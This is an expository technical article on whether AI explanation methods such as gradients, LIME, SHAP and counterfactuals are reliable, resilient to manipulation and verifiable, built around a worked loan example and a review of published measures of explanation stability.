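# Reliability, resilience and verifiability as requirements for AI explanation methods

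## What an explanation method produces and what is asked of it

An explanation method takes an AI model f and an input x and returns a statement E(f, x) about why f gave the output f(x). Lenders, courts and hospitals use models whose outputs affect people's lives, and many of these models are too large for anyone to read. A neural network can have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and no single weight is a reason for an output. Most explanation methods therefore produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for models that weren't designed to be readable.

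An explanation can expose a fault that accuracy figures miss. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Their explanations showed that its output depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This finding assumes that the explanations described the classifier correctly, and an explanation can look sensible without doing so.

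### One refused loan, explained five ways

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of pounds, and years in the current job.

f(x) = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years

The lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has five years in the job scores 30 − 20 + 15 = 25, so the lender refuses.

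The oldest of the common answers to "why?" is the gradient, the rate at which the output moves as each feature moves. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defines the explanation of a classifier's decision as the gradient of its probability function at the input:

E(f, x) = ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ)

For the loan this is (1, −2, 3). Another year in the job adds three points, and another £1,000 of debt subtracts two. An explanation that gives each feature one score is called a feature attribution.

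LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's formula. It draws random variations on x, collects the model's output for each, gives more weight to the variations closest to x, and fits a simple model g to the results:

E(f, x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L is the error of g against f, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. Ribeiro and colleagues use features that are either on or off. A fit to the three loan figures themselves would recover the coefficients 1, −2 and 3 exactly, because the lender's formula is already linear. For a curved model, LIME returns a linear approximation that depends on how widely the random points are spread.

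Shapley values start from a different comparison. They share out the gap between this applicant's score and the average one. Say the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £8,000 and has six years in the job, for a score of 42; our applicant is 17 points short. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP software, add the applicant's features one at a time, record how the expected output changes at each step, and average over every order in which the features could come:

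φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and f(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. For a linear model with independent features, the order of the features doesn't matter, and each score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. The scores are −10 for income, −4 for debt and −3 for years, which add up to the missing 17 points. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive feature scores with all three properties they wanted: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger.

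A counterfactual explanation drops scores altogether and names a small change that would have altered the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate the idea with an applicant much like this one, refused on £30,000, who would have had the loan on £45,000. They search for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

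where y′ is the wanted output and d measures the distance from the real input. Raising λ forces the output towards y′, and d keeps the change small. The lender's formula bears out the £45,000 sentence, since 45 − 20 + 15 = 40. It also bears out two others: the applicant would have got the loan with £2,500 of debt, or with ten years in the job. Which of them the search returns depends on d. When Wachter and colleagues ran it on a small network that predicted law students' grades, plain squared distance moved one student's previous grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. Dividing each feature by its usual spread brought that down to 2.9.

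A sufficient explanation turns the question round and names what would have kept the result the same. It is a set S of features such that

decision(z) = decision(x) for every z in the stated range that agrees with x on S

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) defines an early version as the smallest part of an input that makes all the other features irrelevant to the decision. In the loan example, suppose income can vary by up to £10,000 either way, debt by £5,000 and time in the job by one year. With income fixed at £30,000, the best possible score is 30 − 10 + 18 = 38, so income alone is sufficient for refusal. Debt alone is also sufficient (40 − 20 + 18 = 38), but time in the job is not. If the range for income widens to £15,000, debt is no longer sufficient, so a claim that a feature is sufficient means little without the ranges it assumes. For a large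 network, establishing such a claim requires a proof.

A decision can have more than one sufficient explanation, as our applicant's refusal has two. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of Greg, whom a college's classifier admits. He passed the entrance exam, had applied before and has work experience. Passing the exam is enough for admission when combined with either of the other two facts. Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. By that standard, nobody could tell our applicant that the lender refused "because of your income".

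The five methods differ on which input mattered most. Time in the job ranks first by gradient, income ranks first by Shapley value, and neither of the two smallest sufficient sets includes time in the job. Each method answers a different question, so none of them is wrong. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) notes that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point.

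### One output or the whole model

The explanations so far are local, meaning that each explains one output. A global explanation describes the model across all its inputs. The gradient of the lender's formula is both local and global, because it is (1, −2, 3) for every applicant. If income above £60,000 earned no further points, the refused applicant's gradient would stay the same, but the gradient for someone earning £80,000 would be (0, −2, 3). Both gradients would be correct, but neither would describe the lender's whole policy. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter near one input and hardly at all across the model, or the reverse. To explain a model globally, they pick a small set of representative inputs and show the local explanation of each.

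A refused applicant mostly needs a local explanation, while a regulator who suspects discrimination needs a global one. The regulator may do better without explanations, though. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

### Faithfulness and the three requirements

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust predictions marked by highlighted punctuation, but none of the highlights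 would accurately explain the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. That degree is hard to measure because researchers cannot directly observe the model's decision process, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem.

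Three requirements bear on whether a person can depend on an explanation.

- Reliability: the explanation changes little when the input changes little. This guards against accidental variation, such as two applicants £10 apart in income who receive different reasons through the luck of a random draw. Researchers measure it as stability, the distance the explanation moves for a given small change.
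- Resilience: a person who controls the input, the data, the model or the explainer cannot make the explanation mislead undetected. This guards against somebody with a motive, such as a lender with discrimination to hide.
- Verifiability: someone other than the explainer can check whether the explanation is true. This guards against the reader's dependence on the explainer's word. Sheh and Monteath warn that an end-user may be unable to tell a rationalisation made up afterwards from an account drawn from the decision process itself.

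Verifiability differs from faithfulness because an explanation can be perfectly faithful even if nobody outside the lender can check that it is. Variations on the loan case show that an explanation can also meet some of the three requirements and fail others.

Suppose the lender tells every refused applicant that the decision reflects their overall financial profile. This explanation never changes, so it is as reliable as an explanation can be. But the lender could switch to a model that deducts points for race and keep sending the same explanation, and applicants could not check it, because no fact would contradict it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute an explanation, and this one fails that condition. By the same reasoning, a method whose output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights explains nothing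 about the model.

An explanation method can be resilient without being reliable or verifiable. Suppose a regulator trains the model, takes applicants' figures straight from tax and credit records, and runs the model and the explainer on a sealed machine that flags any tampering, so nobody can manipulate the result unnoticed. The explainer, however, uses a crude form of Shapley values that compares each applicant with one past applicant, drawn at random and never disclosed. If that past applicant earns £80,000, the current applicant's income scores −50. If the next one drawn earns £20,000, an almost identical applicant's income scores +10. The explanation is unreliable, and the people who receive it cannot check it because they know neither the model nor the past applicant used for comparison.

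The counterfactual has the opposite strengths. An applicant told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan can test this by resubmitting the form with that figure. But three different counterfactuals are true of this applicant, and a search that starts from random values may give nearly identical applicants different ones. A lender can also choose which true counterfactual to show. Wachter and colleagues' law-school network used race, previous grades and entrance-exam score as inputs. The counterfactuals for the two Black students in their sample included a change of race, while those for the three white students mentioned only the exam. Someone who read one of those three could confirm that it was true and still have no hint that the model used race. This is why Wachter and colleagues say that when a counterfactual omits a protected attribute, the omission is not evidence that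 the attribute was irrelevant.

### What official and proposed definitions cover

The nearest official statement is *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST IR 8312. Under its principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs ("explanation"), the intended audience should understand the explanation ("meaningful"), and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only within its design conditions and with enough confidence in its output ("knowledge limits"). For example, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

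Explanation accuracy means the same thing as faithfulness. It is close to verifiability but does not guarantee it, because an explanation can be correct without an applicant or auditor being able to check it. A lender could therefore satisfy all four principles and still send out explanations that no applicant can check. Phillips and colleagues include reliability only as one way to evaluate accuracy, by adding noise to the input and measuring how much the explanation changes. They treat manipulation as a risk to manage. Their summary uses the words "reliability" and "resilience" for characteristics of the AI system, listed alongside explainability.

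*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps its audience understand the matter in question. This definition excludes false explanations, which the NIST principles would still count as explanations, though bad ones. Information is correct in this sense if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, though Leue and colleagues concede that models of the surroundings always idealise. They work in requirements engineering, which specifies what software must do, and their examples are a smart coffee machine and a traffic controller. Engineers can have design documents to reason from for such systems, but a trained network comes with no such document. Most LIME and SHAP outputs for large models would fail the definition, so adopting it would leave no word for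 the statements that people actually receive and need to test. The definition works better as a target, though an incomplete one, because none of its requirements concerns manipulation or small changes in the input, and a proof that only the developer sees does little to help the recipient.

### The word "robustness"

Authors use "robustness" for several of these things. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) lists meanings that often diverge, including similar explanations for similar inputs and similar explanations after retraining. Jacovi and Goldberg found it used to mean faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) uses "continuity" instead, to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model, but applies it to both accidental and malicious changes. "Verifiability" can also be confusing, since *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) uses it to mean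 that an explanation is comparable with what experts already believe, which is closer to plausibility.

For counterfactuals, robustness has another meaning. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that most work on the subject examines whether a counterfactual still holds after a small change to the model. This definition is still ambiguous because a model can change in different ways. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) reports that one method's counterfactuals on a breast-cancer dataset remained valid 94% of the time under small bounded changes to the model's parameters, but 11% of the time when the model was retrained from new random starting values.

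From here on, "reliability" refers to how well an explanation holds up under small changes in the input, and "resilience" to how well it holds up against people with a motive to manipulate it. "Verifiability" means that an outside check can establish whether the explanation is true, and agreement with expert opinion does not count as such a check. A counterfactual that still works on a retrained model is "valid under retraining". "Robustness" refers only to the model's output staying the same when its input changes.

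## How far an explanation moves when the input barely changes

The model f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs, so its output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). The gradient, which serves as the explanation here, changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because only the larger input affects the output. The two points are 0.014 apart and their gradients are 1.41 apart, so the explanation moves 100 times as far as the input.

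Shapley values hardly move. If absent features count as zero, adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1.01, and adding it after x₂ raises the output from 1.00 to 1.01, so its Shapley value is the average increase, 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.50 for x₂. Swapping the inputs changes the Shapley values from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51), and the ratio of this change to the change in the input is exactly 1.

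Both cases use the same model and inputs, so the gap between 100 and 1 comes entirely from the explanation method. The common measures also give different sizes for this gap, even in such a small example.

### Four measures of stability

The model stays fixed here, so E(x) is short for E(f, x). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the ratio from the example, taken at its worst:

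L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x, of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

This is the local Lipschitz estimate, named after the mathematical term for functions whose ratio of this kind is bounded. The formula includes every input within ε, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had in mind changes too slight to alter the prediction much. For the gradient of the max model at (1.01, 1.00), the ratio can be higher than 100. The gradient flips on the line x₁ = x₂, only 0.007 away, and inputs just beyond it give a ratio of 200. For Shapley values the ratio never exceeds about 1.14. No value of L is ideal in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they take the maximum over real test examples that lie close together.

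Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division and called the result max-sensitivity:

S(x) = max over x′ within r of x, of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

This is also a worst case over every nearby input, with no condition on the output. The two measures behave differently near a flip. As an input approaches the line x₁ = x₂, L grows without limit for the gradient, because the same flip happens over a shorter and shorter distance, whereas S never exceeds 1.41. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists max-sensitivity among the measures that have become standard. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by sampling random changes, but *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that no finite sample can cover every direction in which an image with many thousands of pixels can change. A sampled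 maximum is therefore only a lower bound on the true one.

Both L and S double if someone doubles every score in the explanation, which makes it hard to compare methods that use different units. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use proportional changes instead:

RIS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

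The formula divides by E(x) and x feature by feature, and ε_min is a small floor that keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The comparison includes only nearby inputs with the same predicted class as x. Relative input stability is again a worst-case measure, and despite its name, a higher value means a less stable explanation. On the max model, the Shapley values score 2.0, while the gradient has no score because the formula divides by the gradient's second entry, which is zero.

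Agarwal and colleagues also defined two variants, because they think an explanation should change when the model's internal workings change. One variant divides by the change in the network's internal activations and the other by the change in its logits, the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities. They show a small network in which neighbouring points received the same class, although some had activations that resembled those of the other class. A measure based only on the input would count the resulting change in explanation as a fault of the explanation method. For the max model, however, the logit variant's score depends on the analyst's choice of ε_min, because the two inputs produce the same output and the denominator falls to that floor.

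Many readers see only the top few reasons, and for them the ranking matters more than the scores. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, therefore measured how many of the k highest-scoring features stay in the top k:

overlap(x, x′) = |top_k(E(x)) ∩ top_k(E(x′))| / k

These tests let each pixel change by up to a fixed amount and require the predicted label to stay the same. They report the average over many images for random changes, and something closer to the worst case for changes found by search. On the max model with k = 1, the overlap is zero for both methods. The Shapley scores moved by only 0.01, but the top feature still changed.

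| Measure | Changes that count | Must the output stay the same? | Worst case or average | Gradient of max | Shapley values of max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Any within ε | No | Worst case | 100 | 1 |
| Max-sensitivity | Any within r | No | Worst case | 1.41 | 0.014 |
| Relative input stability | Small changes | Same class | Worst case | No value | 2.0 |
| Top-1 overlap | Up to a fixed amount per feature | Same class | Average if random, near worst if searched | 0 | 0 |

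The last two columns give the value for the single pair (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01).

Someone worried about rounding errors may care more about typical changes than about the worst one. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score for typical changes, which is computed by adding small random noise to the input and equals 1 when the explanation does not drift at all. Using this score instead of the worst-case ratio can reverse the conclusion about whether an explanation is stable. If noise typically moves each input of the max model by 0.001, the gradient at (1.01, 1.00) will practically never flip, so it looks perfectly stable on average even though its worst-case ratio is still 200.

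It makes sense for applied work to report several measures together. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) does this for detectors of attacks on internet-connected devices. Its protocol shifts nine traffic statistics on a scale of 1% of each one's usual spread and discards any shift that changes the predicted class or moves the confidence much. It then compares the explanations before and after the shift by overlap, rank, direction and size. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" in a different sense, to mean that the model's prediction stays the same when someone adds more features to those the explanation selected.

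### Why gradients jump

A common unit in neural networks is the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The max model can be written as a tiny ReLU network, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its gradient flips at x₁ = x₂, where the ReLU switches on. A large network has a huge number of such switching points, and an input can easily lie close to one.

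Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe this in terms of curvature. Consider all the inputs that give the same output as x. They form a surface, and the gradient at each point stands at right angles to it. On a nearly flat surface, a short walk barely turns the gradient. On a sharply bent one, the gradient can swing round within a step. For networks without sharp corners, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

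‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(x, x′)

where n is the gradient scaled to length one, λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface near x, and d is the distance from x to x′ along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between the two points, so inputs that look almost identical can still have very different gradients. For the max model, the inputs with output 1.01 form a right-angled corner. The curvature at a corner is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit there.

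Rounding off the ReLU's corner restores a limit on how much the gradient can change relative to the input. The softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a smooth approximation of the ReLU, and a smaller β makes it rounder. With β = 1 in the max model, the gradient moves only from about (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025), and the ratio of gradient change to input change drops from 100 to 0.5. But this steadier gradient belongs to a different function, which returns about 1.70 for these inputs, where the real model returns 1.01.

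Ghorbani and colleagues gave a similar account using second derivatives. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, which is why the lender's formula had the same gradient for every applicant. In an image model, tiny changes to each pixel can add up across thousands of pixels. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found explanations of small images harder to disturb than those of large ones. They also stress that each gradient correctly describes the network at its own input, so a jump does not by itself show that the explanation is faulty.

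### What the early experiments found

Ghorbani and colleagues tested three methods of explaining a small network's image classifications, using 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard training collection, that the network had classified correctly. The methods were gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one) and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network). They scored the pixels with each method, then shifted every pixel up or down at random by a barely visible amount. For all three methods, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

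That figure overstates how much the maps visibly changed. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local patches. A pixel that falls from rank 900 to rank 1,100 drops out of the top 1,000, even if a neighbouring pixel replaces it and a reader would see the same highlighted region.

Changes that the experimenters searched for had a much larger effect, moving the highlighted region to another part of the picture while the predicted label stayed the same. Integrated gradients were less affected than the other methods. Dombrowski and colleagues tested six explanation methods on 100 images. They found barely visible changes that made an image's explanation closely match that of a different image, while the network's output typically moved by about 0.001. These results concern resilience as much as reliability, because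 such changes don't occur by accident.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also searched for the nearby input that changes the explanation most. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found a near-identical image that the network gave the same label with almost the same confidence (0.7307 instead of 0.7308), but the gradient map looked very different. On handwritten digits, even random noise greatly changed LIME's explanations, while the predicted probability barely changed.

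They concluded that methods which only query the model, as LIME does, are less stable than gradient-based ones, the reverse of the max example. The amount of searching can't explain this, because they allowed LIME and SHAP only 40 evaluations and the other methods 200, and a shorter search tends to make a method look more stable by finding a smaller maximum. A likelier reason is that the max example uses exact Shapley values, whereas LIME and SHAP in practice estimate their scores from random samples and often group pixels into patches. The sampling or the patches can then change an explanation regardless of the model's curvature.

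Yeh and colleagues found the opposite order for SHAP. Its max-sensitivity was 0.35 on handwritten digits and 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, compared with 0.56 and 1.15 for the gradient multiplied by the input. So we can't assume that either family of methods is more stable.

The methods also differed only modestly on the kind of data a lender would use. Agarwal and colleagues tested six methods, plus random scores as a control, on records of German bank clients, American defendants and people's incomes. They made 50 small changes to each of 100 test cases per dataset. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did best on average, beating the others by 12.7%.

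### Training networks with less curvature

If curvature causes the jumps, a network with less curvature should have steadier gradients. Developers can penalise steep gradients during training, but the extra calculation makes training take about four times as long. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a larger learning rate does about as well with almost no extra computation.

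The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the error, so training can only settle where the error is fairly flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect it. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions about the end of training, flatness with respect to the weights also implies flatness with respect to the input, which lowers the curvature that makes gradients change abruptly.

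To measure the effect, they searched for the nearby input that turned the explanation furthest from its original direction, with a small penalty for changing the output. A score of 0 means the direction did not change, and 2 means it reversed. They ran the test on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with two common image classifiers: ResNet-50, which scans an image with small filters, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches.

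| Training | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Larger learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Standard, with units smoothed afterwards | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |

ResNet-50's explanations turned by roughly 6 degrees instead of 36, and its accuracy rose. The transformer had little to gain because its gradients were already fairly steady. It also needed a smaller learning rate for its final layer, because using a large rate for every layer made training unstable.

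The bottom row shows the same problem as the rounded max function. Smoothing the ReLUs of an already trained ResNet-50 made its explanations perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance. A stability score can therefore be worthless unless accuracy is reported with it.

The gains often did not extend to attention maps, a popular explanation for transformers that shows how much weight the network gives each patch. A standard transformer scales these weights to add up to one. Large learning rates let the weight concentrate on a few patches, and the map can then change more. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the scaling, the larger learning rate made attention maps more stable too, but only with some replacement functions. They trained all of these networks from scratch on small datasets, so it is unclear how much the method would help a large pretrained model.

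The alternative is to change the explanation method instead of the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that its variant of integrated gradients had the lowest max-sensitivity on every ImageNet network it tested, with an average improvement of about 90 times over the next-best method. That ratio is hard to interpret alone, because a constant explanation like the lender's "overall financial profile" would have a max-sensitivity of zero.

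### Changes that an explanation should follow

Some explanations should change predictably when the input does. If a network recognises a cat by its ears and someone shifts the picture ten pixels to the right, the highlighted ears should shift ten pixels to the right too. An explanation that moves with the input like this is equivariant. Other explanations, such as a list of the training images that most influenced the output, should stay the same after the shift.

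Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measure this for a set G of transformations that leave the model's output exactly the same:

Equiv(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ over g in G of s(E(g·x), g·E(x))

Here g·x is the transformed input, g·E(x) is the original explanation after the same transformation, and s is a similarity score that equals 1 when the two explanations point in the same direction. The result is an average, and the changes to the input need not be small, since a rotation can alter nearly every pixel.

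The max model's output stays the same when its two features swap places. The inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) are swaps of each other, and so are their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient therefore gets a perfect equivariance score of 1 for the same change in input that gave it a Lipschitz ratio of 100. Whether the flip counts against the gradient depends on whether one regards the second input as a slightly altered copy of the first or as the first with its features swapped.

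Crabbé and van der Schaar tested explanation methods on models of heart traces, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, text and images. Most of the models were designed so that certain transformations of the input would leave their output exactly the same. Several of the methods failed to give consistent explanations under these transformations. Gradient SHAP, which compares the input with random baselines, produced a clearly different map for a picture of a T-shirt after the picture was shifted, although the model assigned exactly the same probability to both versions. This happened because the random baseline does not shift with the image. A baseline that looks the same after every shift, such as a plain black image, avoids the problem. For explanations that should not change at all, averaging over every transformed copy of the input removes the variation completely.

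Models that are only approximately invariant to a transformation are harder to deal with. In image networks that were approximately invariant to rotations and reflections, the output barely changed under these transformations throughout training, but the equivariance of the gradients fell sharply. Two functions can have nearly equal values but very different slopes, so a stable output does not guarantee a stable gradient.

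Some methods give more stable explanations than the gradient does. *HiLRP* (2026) divides a transformer's output, layer by layer, among the parts of the image. Its tests shifted the images given to Swin-T, a pretrained transformer, which changed the model's internal values slightly. The rank correlation between the maps before and after the shift was about 0.90 for HiLRP and between 0.41 and 0.61 for a gradient map.

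In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that when flipping an image changes its explanation, the new explanation may be accurate because the model may have switched to other evidence. They therefore train the model itself to be more consistent. Their procedure searches for a small set of image regions that is enough to support the prediction, then trains the model to rely on the matching regions after a flip. On ViT-B/16 with 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between explanations before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. Two older procedures, which train the model to produce matching gradient-based maps, left the overlap at 0.14 and 0.13.

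An overlap of 0.27 is still low, even allowing for the measure's extra penalty on large highlighted regions. Some of the benefit may be specific to the search method that Jiao and colleagues used in training. When they checked whether explanations pointed at the right object, the improvement was clear for that method but mixed for a gradient-based method.

### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

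Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate treat two inputs as similar when their numerical values are close, but the model may classify them differently. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, found that random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class for about half of the noisy copies of an image, and noise of 0.06 changed it for 85%. If the explanation changes along with the prediction in such cases, the change reveals little about the explanation method.

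They therefore propose output similarity-based robustness, or OSR, which sets a limit on the difference in output as well:

OSR(x) = average over x′ of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, where |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

F is the logit of the predicted class, and a lower score means a more stable explanation. To find suitable inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate image generator for each test image. The generator learns to produce variations that look like the original, keep its predicted class and have a similar logit.

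They then compared two networks on each of three datasets, which were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. One network was well trained, and the other had stopped training after one or two passes through the data. On the digits, their accuracies were 99% and 69%. An older sensitivity measure, which compares each input with nearby examples of the same predicted class, ranked the explanation methods differently depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. On the X-rays, a gradient variant called guided backpropagation fell from third place to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

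This is decent evidence that the older rankings partly reflected how well the network was trained. It's weaker evidence that the OSR ranking is right, because a measure can be consistently wrong. The limit on how far outputs can differ and still count as similar is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a large δ, and in their examples the logit can move by 5. If the other classes' logits stay fixed, that changes the odds of the predicted class by a factor of up to 148.

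The limit removes only the jumps that come with a change in the output. The two inputs to the max model have exactly the same output, so OSR would include the pair and count the gradient's flip in full. SmoothGrad ranked second for stability on OSR, but it had the lowest score of all the methods for identifying the features that the network relied on.

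## Whether a stable explanation is a correct one

SmoothGrad is highly stable but has low accuracy, which is a problem for the view that stability is a sign of a correct explanation. The usual argument for that view has four steps.

1. Two inputs are close together.
2. The model gives both of them the same output.
3. So the model reached both outputs for the same reasons.
4. So the explanations of the two outputs should match.

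Jacovi and Goldberg found this reasoning behind many tests of faithfulness. They state it as the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They add that, under this assumption, one pair of similar inputs with different explanations is enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require a huge number of pairs.

### The same output for different reasons

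Suppose a lender judges applicants with at least 24 months in their job only on income, which must be at least £35,000. It judges everyone else only on debt, which must be no more than £8,000. Two people each earn £30,000 and owe £10,000, but one has been in the job for 24 months and the other for 23. The lender refuses both, the first because of income and the second because of debt.

The two people have similar inputs and identical outputs, but the reasons for those outputs differ. An explanation that named only income for both people, or only debt for both, would be wrong about one of them. Similarly, the input that determines the output of max(x₁, x₂) switches where x₁ and x₂ are equal.

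A model's output carries little information about how the model reached it. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that a model with two possible answers would give two inputs the same answer half the time even if its reasoning were random. They also trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model kept its answer for 64.0% of the items, and for most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Someone who saw only the answers would have assumed that the model was using the questions. Ju and colleagues conclude that when an explanation changes between similar inputs, the model's reasoning may have changed too.

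Kiourti and colleagues use a stricter test that also requires similar logits, but this doesn't repair the argument, because the reasons for a model's output can change while the output stays the same. A tester could require the model's internal processing to match as well. But to decide which internal differences matter, the tester would already need to know much of what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

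### Explanations that have to hold nearby

A correct explanation can still fail to help the applicant. Suppose the lender tells the person with 23 months in the job that it refused her because of her debt. She spends two months paying off £2,000 and applies again. The explanation of the first refusal was correct, but she now has 25 months in the job, so the lender refuses her because of her income instead.

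Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation must stay roughly constant near an input to be valid around it. They base this argument on what the user needs, without assuming that the model's reasons stay the same. They accept that a developer debugging a model may want an exact trace of each output, including any influence from background noise. But a person who wants to understand the phenomenon being modelled needs the influences that persist from one input to the next.

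*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) builds on this distinction and argues that stability matters to the extent that we want to learn about real patterns in the world. One reason is that measurements have limited precision, and an error too small to matter for the decision shouldn't drastically change the explanation. Hancox-Li also thinks stability matters for some debugging. Developers can check a model's arithmetic without stable explanations, but to improve the model they need to know which of its patterns are real.

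For the two-rule lender, the explanation "You earn less than £35,000 and owe more than £8,000" is both stable and true. Those two facts guarantee a refusal however long the applicant has been in the job. The explanation loses some precision because it mentions a feature that the lender didn't use for that applicant. A method that averaged the two separate explanations would also be stable, but its result, half income and half debt, would describe neither decision.

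### Similar cases and distinct cases

Stability is easy to get if the explanation doesn't have to be informative. A constant explanation, such as the lender's "overall financial profile", is perfectly stable, and any other method can move part of the way there by mixing its scores with a constant c:

E_t(x) = (1 − t) E(x) + t c

‖E_t(x) − E_t(x′)‖ = (1 − t) ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖

With t = 0.9, the explanation moves a tenth as far as before and describes the model no better.

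Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore pair the demand for stability with a second demand. Let z be an input together with its output, d′ a distance between two such cases, and d a distance between explanations. The conditions are

Similar cases: d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε ⇒ d(E(zᵢ), E(zⱼ)) < δ

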